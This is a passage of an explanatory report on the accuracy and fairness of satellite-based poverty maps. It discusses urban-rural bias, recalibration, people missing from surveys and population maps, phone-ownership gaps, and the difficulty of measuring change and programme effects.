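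Unequal shrinkage is more harmful because its errors always favour the same side. Suppose the slope is 0.8 in towns and 0.4 in the countryside, perhaps because villages look more alike from above. A village with a true value of 12 would then typically be predicted at 22.8, and an urban neighbourhood with a true value of 15 at 18. The neighbourhood would come before the village in the queue although the village is poorer, and the same would happen to similar pairs across the country.

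### Town and country in ten countries

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Emily Aiken, Esther Rolf and Joshua Blumenstock looked for such differences between urban and rural places. They used DHS wealth scores in seven countries, an asset index for Mexican municipalities, household income in the United States, and estimates of consumption in Indian villages and towns. The Indian figures come from small area estimation, so they are less reliable than the others.

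For each country, the study used a random 75% of places to fit a ridge regression of wealth on MOSAIKS features from 2019 images, then predicted wealth in the remaining 25%. It repeated this with 100 random splits. Because the splits were random, accuracy in a region without any surveys would probably be lower than in these tests.

The table shows average results. The fourth column gives the rank correlation when a model predicts only whether a place is urban and the predicted probability stands in for wealth. The last two columns give the share of chosen places that are rural in a simulated programme for the poorest fifth of places.

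| Country | R² | Rank correlation, predicted wealth | Rank correlation, predicted chance of being urban | Rural share if chosen by measured wealth | Rural share if chosen by predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
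| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In Honduras and Indonesia, a model that only separates urban from rural areas ranks places by wealth almost as well as a model trained on wealth. Much of the wealth model's national accuracy in such countries therefore comes from a distinction that any statistics office can already make. In India and the United States, the urban-rural model ranks places by wealth poorly, so the wealth model is clearly picking up something else.

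The models were worse at ranking places within urban or rural areas than across a whole country. Rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. In every country, the correlation for at least one group was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Part of this drop is unavoidable because wealth varies less within a group than across the country, but the lower accuracy still affects an agency that works only in villages.

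Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock also simulated programmes for the poorest fifth of urban places and the poorest fifth of rural places. They report recall, the share of these poorest places that the programme selects, so exclusion error is 100% minus recall. Choosing places at random would give a recall of 20%.

| Programme for the poorest fifth of | Recall | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| all places | 54–71% | 29–46% |
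| urban places | 46–65% | 35–54% |
| rural places | 38–73% | 27–62% |

In the worst case, a rural programme would miss about six in ten of the villages it was meant to reach. The models ranked urban places more accurately than rural ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and rural places more accurately in the other seven countries.

### Why the bias differs between countries

In all ten countries, the models overestimated the wealth of rural places on average and underestimated that of urban places. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, because rural places are poorer on average in every country in the sample. An aid programme guided by the predictions chose too few rural places in eight countries and too many in the Philippines and the United States.

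Prediction errors can leave rural places off a list of the poorest places. Suppose 60% of a country's places are rural, and measured wealth averages 20 in rural places and 45 in urban ones. Because the images do not separate the two groups perfectly, the predictions average 24 and 39. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, and more urban places have predictions below those of poor villages. If nearly all of the poorest places are rural, putting an urban place on the list by mistake will usually leave out a village. In Honduras, 99.7% of the poorest places are rural, so almost every error that swaps an urban place with a rural one leaves out a village.

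Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tested whether random noise would have the same effect by adding random errors to the measured wealth of each place, as large on average as the satellite model's errors, and running the programme again. In most countries this made rural places look too rich compared with urban ones, usually by more than the satellite model did. So something in the satellite predictions must counteract this bias.

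They attribute this to the models' reliance on built-up area. Where dense building usually goes along with wealth, a model predicts high wealth for densely built places in general, including slums. The urban poor then drop off the list and rural places move up. This seems to outweigh the effect of shrinkage in the Philippines and the United States, because the satellite model raised the rural share there, whereas random noise alone would have lowered it.

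Small changes in the rural share can mean a large loss for whichever group is in the minority. In the Philippines, urban places made up 6.4% of those chosen when they should have made up 9.7%, so the urban poor lost about a third of their share.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock link it to how closely wealth follows urbanization, which they describe as weak in the Philippines and the United States. But by their own figures, the correlation in the Philippines (0.53) is similar to Mexico's (0.51) and higher than India's (0.30), and the programme still chose too few rural places in Mexico and India. They also compared 100 random splits within each country. In splits with more shrinkage, the programme tended to choose fewer rural places in all ten countries, though the relationship was mostly very weak. In splits where predicted wealth followed predicted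 urbanization more closely, it chose clearly more rural places only in the United States (a correlation of 0.47), and in three countries the relationship had the opposite sign. The explanation based on built-up area is plausible, but there is little evidence for it outside the United States.

A group's average error can also be a misleading guide to whether it will receive too little aid. Nigeria's rural places ranked slightly too low in predicted wealth on average, which should have brought them more aid, yet the programme chose too few of them. This can happen when a model underestimates the wealth of ordinary villages but overestimates that of the poorest ones, so an audit has to look at places near the cutoff that a programme will use.

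Most mistakes occur within urban or rural areas, not between them. In Peru, at least 29% of the chosen places were selected wrongly, but only 7.6% of all chosen places were urban. The programme must mostly have selected less poor villages in place of poorer ones, and correcting for differences between urban and rural areas cannot fix that.

### Two ways to recalibrate

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tested two corrections. One, mean recalibration, shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount, so that the group's average prediction matches its measured average in the training data. In the imagined country above, it would subtract 4 points from every rural prediction and add 6 to every urban one. A village with a prediction of 23 and a neighbourhood with one of 21 would become 19 and 27, which puts the village first.

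Mean recalibration improved the allocation in many of the countries where shrinkage was the main problem, and it raised R² by up to 0.02. But it always moves aid toward the countryside. If a slum with a measured wealth of 12 has a prediction of 30 because it is densely built, recalibration raises the prediction to 36, and the slum is even less likely to get aid. In the Philippines and the United States, where the programme already chose too many rural places, the corrected predictions can lead it to choose even more of them. In Mexico, the correction turned a shortage of rural places into an excess.

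Threshold recalibration gives each group its own cutoff without changing the predictions. If 90% of the poorest places in the training data are rural, a programme that can cover 100 places selects the 90 rural and 10 urban places with the lowest predictions. This works whether the bias disadvantages urban or rural places, and in all ten countries the resulting urban-rural split was statistically indistinguishable from the correct one.

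That success is partly due to the test's design, because the training and test places came from the same survey. If the survey is several years old and a drought has since impoverished the countryside, the quota will still reflect the earlier split. The quota also sets only the number of places in each group, so the programme would still choose its 90 villages by their predictions, with all the errors the models make among villages.

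Both recalibration methods need to know which places are urban, including those that were not surveyed. When Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock used urban and rural labels predicted from the images, mean recalibration brought no significant improvement in most countries and threshold recalibration brought none. This is probably because the labels were predicted from the same features as wealth, so they added little information. A poor neighbourhood and a rich one with the same features get the same wealth prediction and the same urban label, so any correction shifts both predictions by the same amount.

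Assigning a true rural or urban label is difficult because countries define "rural" differently. In the Mexican data, a municipality counts as rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500, while in the American data, an area can count as rural if its largest town has just under 20,000. The definition affects any statistic about rural welfare. EPAR, a research group at the University of Washington, estimated that 3% of a rural population had electricity under a definition based on the local economy and 9% under one based on night lights. A label derived from night lights would also be a poor choice for recalibration if the wealth model already uses night lights.

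Another approach is to change the features themselves. *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (Zhang and Chunara, 2024) altered self-supervised pretraining to remove misleading features that are distributed unevenly between urban and rural areas. This reduced the urban-rural gap in accuracy, but the task was to identify land cover such as roads, and the result may not carry over to estimating wealth. Roads are much the same in both settings, so a model that identifies them loses little when training removes the features of their surroundings. But the features that differ between urban and rural areas are also among the best predictors of wealth, and removing them could lower accuracy for everyone.

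### Poor regions, single-sector economies and unusual neighbours

The ten-country study divided places only into urban and rural. In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) asked more generally where in East Africa models do worst when researchers extend them to unsurveyed areas. The models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. They tended to underestimate it in wealthier, more urban places with more varied economies.

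Overestimates for poor regions and underestimates for rich ones are expected, because the predictions of any imperfect model tend to shrink toward the mean. The result for single-sector economies is more surprising. One possible reason is that welfare in a district that depends on one crop varies heavily with that crop's price and the last harvest, which images hardly reflect. A district with several sources of income is more likely to get through a bad year.

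Ru and colleagues also tested whether these biases would disappear with spatial models, which account for where places are, for instance by letting a feature's weight vary by region. The spatial models were more accurate overall, but only marginally so in the areas where ordinary models had done badly. A model can estimate separate weights for a region only if enough places there have been surveyed, and poor rural regions often have few surveyed places. Ru and colleagues conclude that these regions need better training data and better satellite measures, which cost more than a new algorithm.

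Location can also be a source of error for a community that differs from its surroundings. Algama and colleagues estimated deprivation in 13,985 of Sri Lanka's smallest administrative divisions and found that errors were 10.8% higher in divisions whose wealth was unlike that of their neighbours. They call this spatial isolation bias, and by their definition a poor settlement in a prosperous suburb is isolated, while a remote village among equally poor villages is not.

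The model probably pulls predictions toward the local average, much as shrinkage pulls them toward the national one. Rainfall, distance to roads and other map layers change slowly across the land, so they hardly differ between the settlement and the suburb. If such layers account for half of a prediction, a settlement at 15 surrounded by areas at 50 could end up near 32. This explanation fits the finding that isolation and error were more strongly linked in the model that used only satellite and map data than in the others, but Algama and colleagues have not confirmed the cause. The extra 10.8% error is modest and applies to rich enclaves as well as poor ones, but when the map is used to hand out aid, it can disadvantage only the poor ones.

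### Caste, ethnicity and gender

Far fewer researchers have checked whether the errors fall more heavily on particular social groups. In 2023, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock knew of no systematic study of fairness in satellite-based poverty maps. They compared urban and rural areas partly because race, age and religion often correlate with where people live. Kondmann and Zhu (2021) conducted one of the few earlier audits they list, examining whether estimates of poverty and electrification were biased across villages in rural India. In *Equitable AI*, Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025) explored the role of gender in models that predict asset wealth from satellite and other geographic data.

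An audit by caste or ethnicity must first account for the shrinkage of predictions toward the mean. Suppose one group's villages average 20 on a welfare index and another's average 40, with a national mean of 30. If the slope is 0.7 for everybody, the predictions average 23 and 37. The model overestimates the poorer group by 3 points and underestimates the richer one by 3, even though it gives villages that look alike the same prediction. This still disadvantages the poorer group under a fixed cutoff, but the shrinkage alone would not affect a programme that ranks places.

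To check for errors other than shrinkage toward a common mean, a researcher can compare villages from the two groups that have the same measured wealth. If villages with a measured wealth of 15 have an average prediction of 19 in one group and 25 in the other, shrinkage cannot explain the difference. The second group may build with a material that is a sign of wealth elsewhere in the country, or live in a region that received a paved road for reasons unrelated to its income. This difference would also distort a ranking of villages by need, because it would place the second group's villages behind equally poor villages in the first.

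Many inequalities between groups are too local for such a comparison. A lower-caste hamlet at the edge of a richer village gets the village's estimate, which may be accurate for the village as a whole but far too high for the hamlet. Differences between women and men are even more local. An asset index describes the whole household and does not record who owns the phone or decides when to sell the bicycle.

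Researchers could run more of these audits with existing surveys that recorded each household's group and included enough households from each group. A group that is small or lives in places that interviewers avoid may have only a handful of clusters in the sample, too few to distinguish bias from chance. For people without any measurements of their welfare, researchers have nothing to compare the predictions with.

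## What happens to people who are missing from the training data?

A model estimates people's welfare even where nobody has measured it. It assigns a refugee camp the average wealth of surveyed villages that look like it, and the finished map doesn't mark that estimate as less reliable. People can also be missing from the population data that accompany a poverty map, or from the phone records that some models use.

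Suppose a share *m* of a district's people is missing from the data. Their average wealth is *W*ₘ, and the average of everyone else is *W*꜀. Even a model that is exactly right about everyone else then gets the district's average wrong by

error = *m* × (*W*꜀ − *W*ₘ).

In an invented district, 20% of people live in a camp with an average IWI of 15, and the rest have an average of 30. The true average is 27, but the model's estimate is 30. A test on held-out survey clusters, all of them outside the camp, would give an R² of 1. The error depends on how many people are missing and how much poorer they are, and the test contains no information about either.

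### Outside the survey

The DHS and similar surveys interview households in ordinary dwellings, which leaves out people who live in prisons, barracks, hospitals and orphanages or sleep on the street. Nomads may move on after a survey team lists the households in an area but before it returns to interview them. In a war zone, whole districts can drop out of the sample. Displaced people often arrive after the census from which surveyors draw their clusters, and national surveys rarely include refugees, as Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues note in *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026).

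A survey cannot count the people it leaves out, so the number missing is largely unknown, but checks on census completeness give some idea of it. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2025), in *How Accurate Are High Resolution Settlement Maps at Predicting Population Counts*, report that Colombia's 2018 census missed 8.5% of the population, and more than 31% in the worst-covered tenth of places. Coverage was especially patchy in the Amazon region, which is hard to reach and home to indigenous communities. A quarter of the world's countries have population totals that are more than ten years old, and twelve last counted their people before 2000.

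Cross-validation does not reveal this gap, even when researchers set aside whole regions or countries. If surveyors skip the camps in every country, no test set will include any camps.

### A test among displaced people

Researchers need a separate survey of people outside a standard model's training data to find out how it performs for them. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has carried out several such surveys, and its researchers led the study by Ndung'u and colleagues. They started with a neural network trained on 140 DHS surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries, carried out between 1990 and 2020. The network receives a series of Landsat images of the same place, along with night lights. One part of it divides each image into patches and relates them to each other, and another combines the images from different dates.

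UNHCR's surveys covered refugees, former refugees, returnees, people displaced within their own country, and host communities. They reached about 17,900 households in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia between 2023 and 2025. The researchers turned the answers into a socioeconomic index from 0 to 100, which resembles the IWI but also includes food and land. They divided the study areas into square cells 6.72 km wide, averaged the index over the households interviewed in each cell, and kept the 608 cells with at least five households.

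The researchers first tested zero-shot transfer by using the DHS model unchanged. They then fine-tuned it on the UNHCR surveys, keeping the early layers, which respond to general visual patterns, and retraining most of the others. They divided each country into four groups of regions, trained the model on two, used a third to choose the best version, and tested that version on the fourth.

| | South Sudan | Cameroon | Zambia |
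|---|---|---|---|
| Households interviewed | 9,342 | 4,547 | 4,041 |
| Cells | 211 | 238 | 159 |
| R², DHS model unchanged | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.49 |
| Correlation, DHS model unchanged | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| R², after fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Correlation, after fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Average error after fine-tuning, in points | 3.55 | 5.48 | 4.53 |

In Zambia, the unchanged model's squared errors were about one and a half times as large as those from simply predicting the average for every cell. The model's predictions stayed close to the average of the general population it was trained on, while displaced people's scores were mostly at the lower end of the scale.

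A difference of scale could explain part of this failure, since the UNHCR index is not the one the DHS model was trained to predict, but it cannot explain the low correlations. An agency that used the unchanged model only to rank places would still have ranked them poorly.

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new survey labels, because the researchers also gave the fine-tuned model data on building density and height that the original model did not have. In South Sudan, the two tests also seem to have used quite different sets of cells, since the published errors imply that the surveyed values varied about five times as much in the zero-shot test as in the later one. The comparison is cleaner in Zambia, where the variation was similar in both tests and R² rose from −0.49 to 0.44.

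Ndung'u and colleagues take the improvement over the unchanged DHS model as evidence that the DHS training was useful, but that model is a weak baseline. To establish that the training helped, they would need to compare the fine-tuned model with a simpler one fitted to the UNHCR surveys alone, such as a ridge regression on MOSAIKS features. The training data included labels from all three countries, so the results don't show how the model would perform in a fourth.

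### Camps and their neighbours

In cells that touch a refugee or displacement camp, the fine-tuned model reached an R² of 0.66, compared with 0.41 in other cells. Ndung'u and colleagues suggest that camps may be easier to assess from above because their layout and density are more consistent. They also caution that each cell is much larger than most camps, so it includes host communities up to 3–5 km away.

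Who gets surveyed affects the labels as well as the images. Suppose surveyors in one cell interview 40 refugee households with an average score of 15 and 10 host households with an average score of 30. The cell's label is 18. If they had interviewed 25 of each, the label would be 22.5, although the people and the satellite image would be the same. The model therefore has to predict, in part, how the survey team divided its interviews.

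The cells are also too coarse for some aid decisions. An estimate of 18 could describe a cell where everyone is equally poor or one where refugees are destitute and their neighbours are fairly comfortable, so the model cannot help an agency decide whether to send aid to the camp, the nearby villages or both.

The figures for three Zambian settlements show how little the model could distinguish between camps in that country.

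| Settlement | Households | Average index | Standard deviation between households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayukwayukwa | 684 | 17.3 | 8.2 |
| Meheba | 1,025 | 17.6 | 9.5 |
| Mantapala | 450 | 15.9 | 6.4 |

The three settlements' averages are within 1.7 points of each other, but the model's average error in cells touching camps was 4.4 points, so it would often rank the settlements in the wrong order. Most of the variation is between households in the same settlement, which the model cannot detect. The R² of 0.66 comes from all three countries combined, so some of it may reflect differences between countries or between the areas around camps.

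The researchers also ran the fine-tuned model on newer images of South Sudan. The predicted average fell by 12% from 2023 to 2024 and by 27% from 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with the effects of the war in neighbouring Sudan. No later survey has confirmed the drop. The researchers recommend using such estimates to decide where to send assessment teams rather than as official welfare figures.

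### Missing from the population map

An agency that uses a poverty map also needs to know how many people live in each place. It usually gets this from a gridded population dataset, which estimates the number of people in each small cell of land. The makers of these datasets start with census totals for larger areas and distribute the people over the cells, often using satellite data on buildings, roads or night lights. If a dataset shows a hamlet's cell as empty, an agency that multiplies poverty rates by population would count no poor people there, even if its wealth estimate for the hamlet is correct.

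Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked these maps without a census by using resettlement records from dams. When a government builds a large dam, it has to resettle the people who live where the reservoir will be, and dam authorities report how many moved. The researchers compared these reports with the populations that five global datasets placed inside the outlines of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. They used maps from five to nine years before each dam's completion, when most residents should still have been there. They also increased the mapped populations by 23%, because the outlines tended to be smaller than the reported reservoirs.

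All five datasets had far too few people in these areas. WorldPop came closest, at 53% below the reported total. GWP, GRUMP and LandScan were 65% to 68% below it, and GHS-POP was 84% below. GHS-POP put almost nobody in several areas that had more than 1,000 reported residents. It places people only where satellites have detected buildings, and an earlier test had found that it detected about 4% of rural buildings.

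The paper's statement that even the most accurate dataset underestimates the rural population by half attracted wide attention, but it is based on far fewer than the study's 307 sites. That dataset, WorldPop, has no maps from before 2000, and only 63 of the sites have reference years from 2000 to 2010, so its 53% underestimate comes from 63 sites at most. The underestimate shrank from about 80% to 32% over those years. The study has no data after 2010, and Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that their sites are not a representative sample of rural areas.

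### The reply from the map makers

In *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (2025), Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include makers of several of these datasets, argue that a reservoir is a particularly bad place to test a population map. The models are built as if lakes and rivers had always been where they are now. If a valley flooded in 2008, a map for 2000 may show it as water and place its residents in nearby cells. Uhl and colleagues estimate that this affects less than 2% of the world's rural population, and that those people are mostly "misplaced" rather than missing.

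For example, a map could place all 1,000 residents of a flooded valley in the surrounding hills. It would then undercount the reservoir area's population by 100%, but its total for the district would be correct.

According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to 5 km beyond the reservoirs. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the maps are right. They all depend on census data, so they could agree and still miss the same people.

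Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) also object in *Billions uncounted?* that people may leave long before a dam is finished. At one German reservoir, construction took almost 30 years and the authorities bought the settlements near the beginning, so the population map may have been correct in showing few people there. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and found their results robust, but those maps would not be early enough in such a case.

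The results also depend heavily on China, which has 203 of the 307 sites. Without the Chinese sites, GRUMP's undercount shrinks from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's grows from 53% to 71%. This weakens the original paper's advice to prefer WorldPop for large-scale work.

Koebe and colleagues also object that percentage errors look large where few people live. At another German reservoir, only about 13 residents were left, so an estimate of 7 or 8 would be off by almost half. This is a good reason to ignore the result for Germany, which comes from three dams and roughly 100 people. The objection matters much less for the global figures, because Láng-Ritter and colleagues calculated those from the total population of all sites, and 13 people hardly change that total.

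The evidence that the maps put people in the wrong places is much stronger than the evidence that half of rural people are uncounted. The datasets distribute people counted in censuses, so they could undercount rural people by half only if censuses missed well over a billion people or the maps placed that many in towns. In a later note on Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, the researchers say that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

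Misplacement is still a serious problem for anyone trying to find poor villages. If a map shifts a hamlet's 300 people to a market town 4 km away, the national total is unaffected, but an agency planning deliveries by cell would send nothing to the hamlet. Such shifts probably also tend to favour places that are already better off. Koebe and colleagues explain that population maps typically assign people from small settlements to the nearest larger one. *Addressing bias in national population density models*, a study of rural Senegal, points out that models using night lights are biased toward urban areas because many villages have no electricity. But Láng-Ritter and colleagues found no significant link between a country's electrification and the size of the undercount, so poor lighting may explain less of the undercount than expected.

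A wealth model's R² does not help detect people whom the population map puts in the wrong place. Every test cluster is a place where interviewers found households, so the test never includes an inhabited cell that the map shows as empty. Tests of the population maps have a related weakness. Darin and colleagues note that researchers who estimate population without a census usually test their models on a small sample of counted places, which cannot show whether the totals for larger areas are right.

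### Without a phone

In the second half of 2024, the World Bank (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 141 economies for its Global Findex. In low- and middle-income economies, 84% of adults owned a mobile phone. Women were 9 percentage points less likely to own one than men, and poorer adults 8 points less likely than richer ones. Assuming there are about as many women as men, roughly one in five women and one in nine men had no phone, so women made up nearly two thirds of the adults without one.

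More than 300 million women in South Asia have no phone. *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, gives a total of 400 million for all low- and middle-income countries. The two figures probably come from different definitions or surveys, because together they would leave fewer than 100 million women without phones in the rest of the developing world, including all of Africa.

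The income gap in the Findex compares adults in the poorest 40% of households with everyone else, and the poorer group accounts for only about half of the people without phones. An agency therefore could not assume that everyone without a phone qualifies for aid. But if it chooses recipients from phone records alone, it excludes all of them, as happened in Togo's cash programme. The World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025) concludes that income affects phone ownership more than gender does, even though the average gender gap is slightly larger. Income gaps exist everywhere, while gender gaps are concentrated in certain countries.

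The headline gaps do not include age, but the World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?* lists difficulty with reading and typing among the reasons people give for not having a phone. This probably affects older people more in countries where schooling expanded recently. Cost is by far the most common reason. Free phones may not solve the problem, because women who received them in studies in Tanzania and Malawi often sold them or lost control of them to a relative.

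Many countries also require identification to buy a SIM card. In six of the eight economies where the fewest people have ID, trouble buying or registering a SIM card was the most common difficulty that people without ID reported. Refugees who fled without their papers are likely to have the same problem, so some of the people missing from household surveys are probably missing from phone records too.

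A phone owner's records may contain little information. About a quarter of phone owners in developing countries have a basic phone without a web browser. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that women are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Features based on data use record nothing for people who only call and text, so a model may have less information about them or wrongly predict that they are poor.

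Researchers test phone-based models by matching survey answers to phone records, so the tests cannot include people without records. The Rwandan estimates matched a survey that included households without phones, but only as district averages.

### What a small survey adds

More satellite images would not solve these problems, because a model needs labels to learn how a camp's appearance relates to its residents' welfare. Retraining on UNHCR's household interviews, together with the building data, turned a useless model into a moderately accurate one, even though UNHCR interviewed only about 1.5% as many households as the DHS model was trained on.

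For a camp that surveyors have visited, the survey gives a better estimate than the model. With 684 households and a standard deviation of 8.2, the average for Mayukwayukwa has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points if the sample was random. If neighbours were so alike that the variance of that average was 5.8 times as large, as in the national survey example, the margin would still be 1.5 points, whereas the model's average error around camps was 4.4. The model is therefore mainly useful for camps without a survey, and for the years between surveys if later rounds confirm its predictions.

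A small survey can also correct estimates for a whole district. In the invented district, leaving out the camp made the average 3 points too high. If surveyors interviewed 100 randomly chosen households in the camp, with a standard deviation of 8, they would know its average to within about 1.6 points. Because the camp holds 20% of the population, this would leave an uncertainty of about 0.3 points in the district's average. To combine the camp's average with the rest of the district's, they would also need a reliable count of the camp's residents.

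Population estimates also need data collected on the ground. Satellite images can show that a valley has 200 houses, but not whether 600 or 1,200 people live in them. Researchers have therefore counted everyone in a sample of small areas and used a model to relate the counts to buildings and other map data. Fewer than 1,500 such areas were enough in each case to produce estimates for all of Nigeria and for several provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Darin and colleagues compared two types of model in Colombia. They found that a Bayesian model, which builds in assumptions about how population varies and includes a measure of uncertainty in its results, performed better when data were scarce or biased, while a more flexible machine-learning model did better when data were detailed and unbiased. Neither model can correct for a sample that leaves out the same remote places as the census.

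Surveyors can also do home interviews with people who don't own phones to find out how much poorer they are than phone owners in the same area. A phone-based model still couldn't score them individually, because it would have no records for them, but an agency could use the survey results to decide how much aid to reserve for them. Roofs and neighbourhood averages are not much of a guide to the welfare of people in prisons or on the street, so any estimate for them has to start with interviews.

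## Can satellite estimates track change or show whether a programme worked?

Welfare in South Sudan fell by 27% in two years according to a satellite model's estimates, but no survey has confirmed the drop. The accuracy figures reported so far do little to show whether it is real, because a model can distinguish rich places from poor ones very well and still fail to detect that one of them is growing richer.

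### Why change is harder to predict than wealth

Wealth usually differs much more between villages than it changes within one village over ten years. A prediction error that is small compared with the differences between villages can therefore be larger than the change within a village.

Suppose wealth has a variance of 225 between villages and a model has an R² of 0.80, so its errors have a variance of 45. Over the decade, villages' wealth changes by different amounts, with a variance of 36. A researcher who subtracts the earlier prediction from the later one gets

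R² for change = 1 − 2 × 45 × (1 − *r*) / 36,

where *r* is the correlation between a village's errors in the two years. If the errors are unrelated, R² is −1.5, which is far worse than assuming that every village changed by the average amount. If *r* is 0.8, it is 0.5.

Subtracting one year's estimate from another's cancels errors that have a lasting cause. A village that builds with dark local stone may look too poor in both years, but its estimated change can still be right. Errors caused by haze or a late rainy season do not cancel, because they can affect one year and not the other. Stable predictions are not enough to track change. A model that relies only on terrain and distance to the coast will predict no change anywhere, because these inputs never change.

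Training a model directly on change is difficult because the DHS samples new clusters in each round, so hardly any village has labels from two years. Earlier models, such as the one by Yeh and colleagues, therefore learned mostly from differences between places. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) describe previous results on change as relatively poor and the available labels as noisy.

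Censuses offer a better test because they cover the same places each time. In *Dynamic, High-Resolution Wealth Measurement in Data-Scarce Environments*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues used detailed census extracts from four African countries to evaluate several satellite methods. The 2026 study used repeated censuses in Malawi and Mozambique to test a newer model, Tempov.

### Tempov: training a model to ignore the seasons

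Tempov starts with self-supervised pretraining on three million pairs of Landsat images from about 250,000 settlements worldwide. Each pair shows the same place in the same year but in different seasons. A "student" network receives one image and a "teacher" network receives the other. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The student must also match the teacher's output for patches hidden in the student's image.

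Matching images from the same year trains the network to ignore seasonal changes but not new roads or houses, because few are built between the two dates.

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on wealth labels. Because labels are scarce, they kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small correction to some of them. For each place the model predicts both a wealth value *ŷ* and a variance σ², and training minimizes

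log σ² + (*y* − *ŷ*)² / σ².

A large σ² reduces the influence of a label that fits badly, perhaps because its coordinates are wrong. The first term keeps the model from assigning a large σ² everywhere.

The table shows R² for an asset index in the two countries.

| What the model predicted | Labels it had | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in the earlier census (2008, 2007) | full census | 0.87 | 0.74 |
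| Wealth in the later census (2018, 2017) | full census | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Change over the decade | both full censuses | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Wealth in the earlier census | later census, 5% of earlier one | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Change over the decade | later census, 5% of earlier one | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The 0.69 in Malawi is impressive. The models that Zheng and colleagues compared with Tempov, including a convolutional network of the kind Yeh and colleagues used, lost much of their accuracy when predicting change, and many did little better than chance. But a country with two full censuses already has data on how its villages changed. A country with sparse data could expect something closer to the figures of about 0.3, and even those depend on a complete recent census.

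These results also help with the choice between an old census and new images. Zheng and colleagues found that the earlier census alone predicted the later one with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, so a ten-year-old census can be a very bad guide to current wealth. The negative figure may exaggerate the problem, because R² falls if everyone becomes richer by the same amount, even though the order of villages stays the same. A small new survey could correct such a shift without any images.

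Combining an old census with a newer survey and satellite images seems to work well. When Zheng and colleagues trained Tempov on Malawi's 2008 census and then on only 144 places from a 2016 survey, it was about as accurate as competing models trained on the whole survey.

Tempov was also trained on 42,993 DHS clusters from 34 African countries, and its R² for wealth levels was 0.63. It was used to map wealth across the whole continent in 2015 and 2025. Comparing the two maps gives estimated gains mainly in parts of West and East Africa and estimated declines in parts of Southern and Central Africa.

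This map of change has much weaker support than the results for Malawi and Mozambique. Zheng and colleagues compared it with trends in GDP per person in eight selected countries and found broad agreement. But they also estimate that national factors account for only about a third of the variation in predicted change, so most of what the map shows cannot be checked against national GDP. For some countries, including Namibia and South Africa, all the labels come from a single survey, so the model was not trained on any examples of how images change when people there grow richer or poorer.

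### Why estimated effects come out too small

A village in a programme might have grown richer without it, so tracking change alone can't show whether the programme worked. Researchers therefore compare places that had the programme with similar places that did not. If they assign the programme at random, they can estimate its effect by subtracting the average wealth of the places without it from that of the places with it.

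Predicted wealth distorts this comparison even if the random assignment is perfect. Since predictions shrink toward the mean, the difference between the groups shrinks too. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, write the prediction as

*ŷ* = *k*·*y* + *m* + *e*,

where *y* is true wealth, *k* is between 0 and 1, *m* is a constant and *e* is noise that averages zero in both groups. The difference between the groups' average predictions is then

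(*k* × treated average + *m*) − (*k* × control average + *m*) = *k* × true effect.

Subtracting the control group's average prediction from the treated group's removes the constant *m*, but the difference is still multiplied by *k*. With a *k* of 0.6 and an *m* of 12, a treated group with a true average of 35 has an average prediction of 33, and a control group with a true average of 30 has an average prediction of 30. The programme raised wealth by 5 points but appears to have raised it by 3. Adding more villages would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. A ministry that required a gain of at least 4 points to continue the programme would wrongly cancel it.

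A common mistake is to train a model elsewhere, use it to predict the outcome for the treated and comparison groups, and subtract the averages. In *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024) surveyed articles in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that used satellite or similar data as outcomes, and found that half did this.

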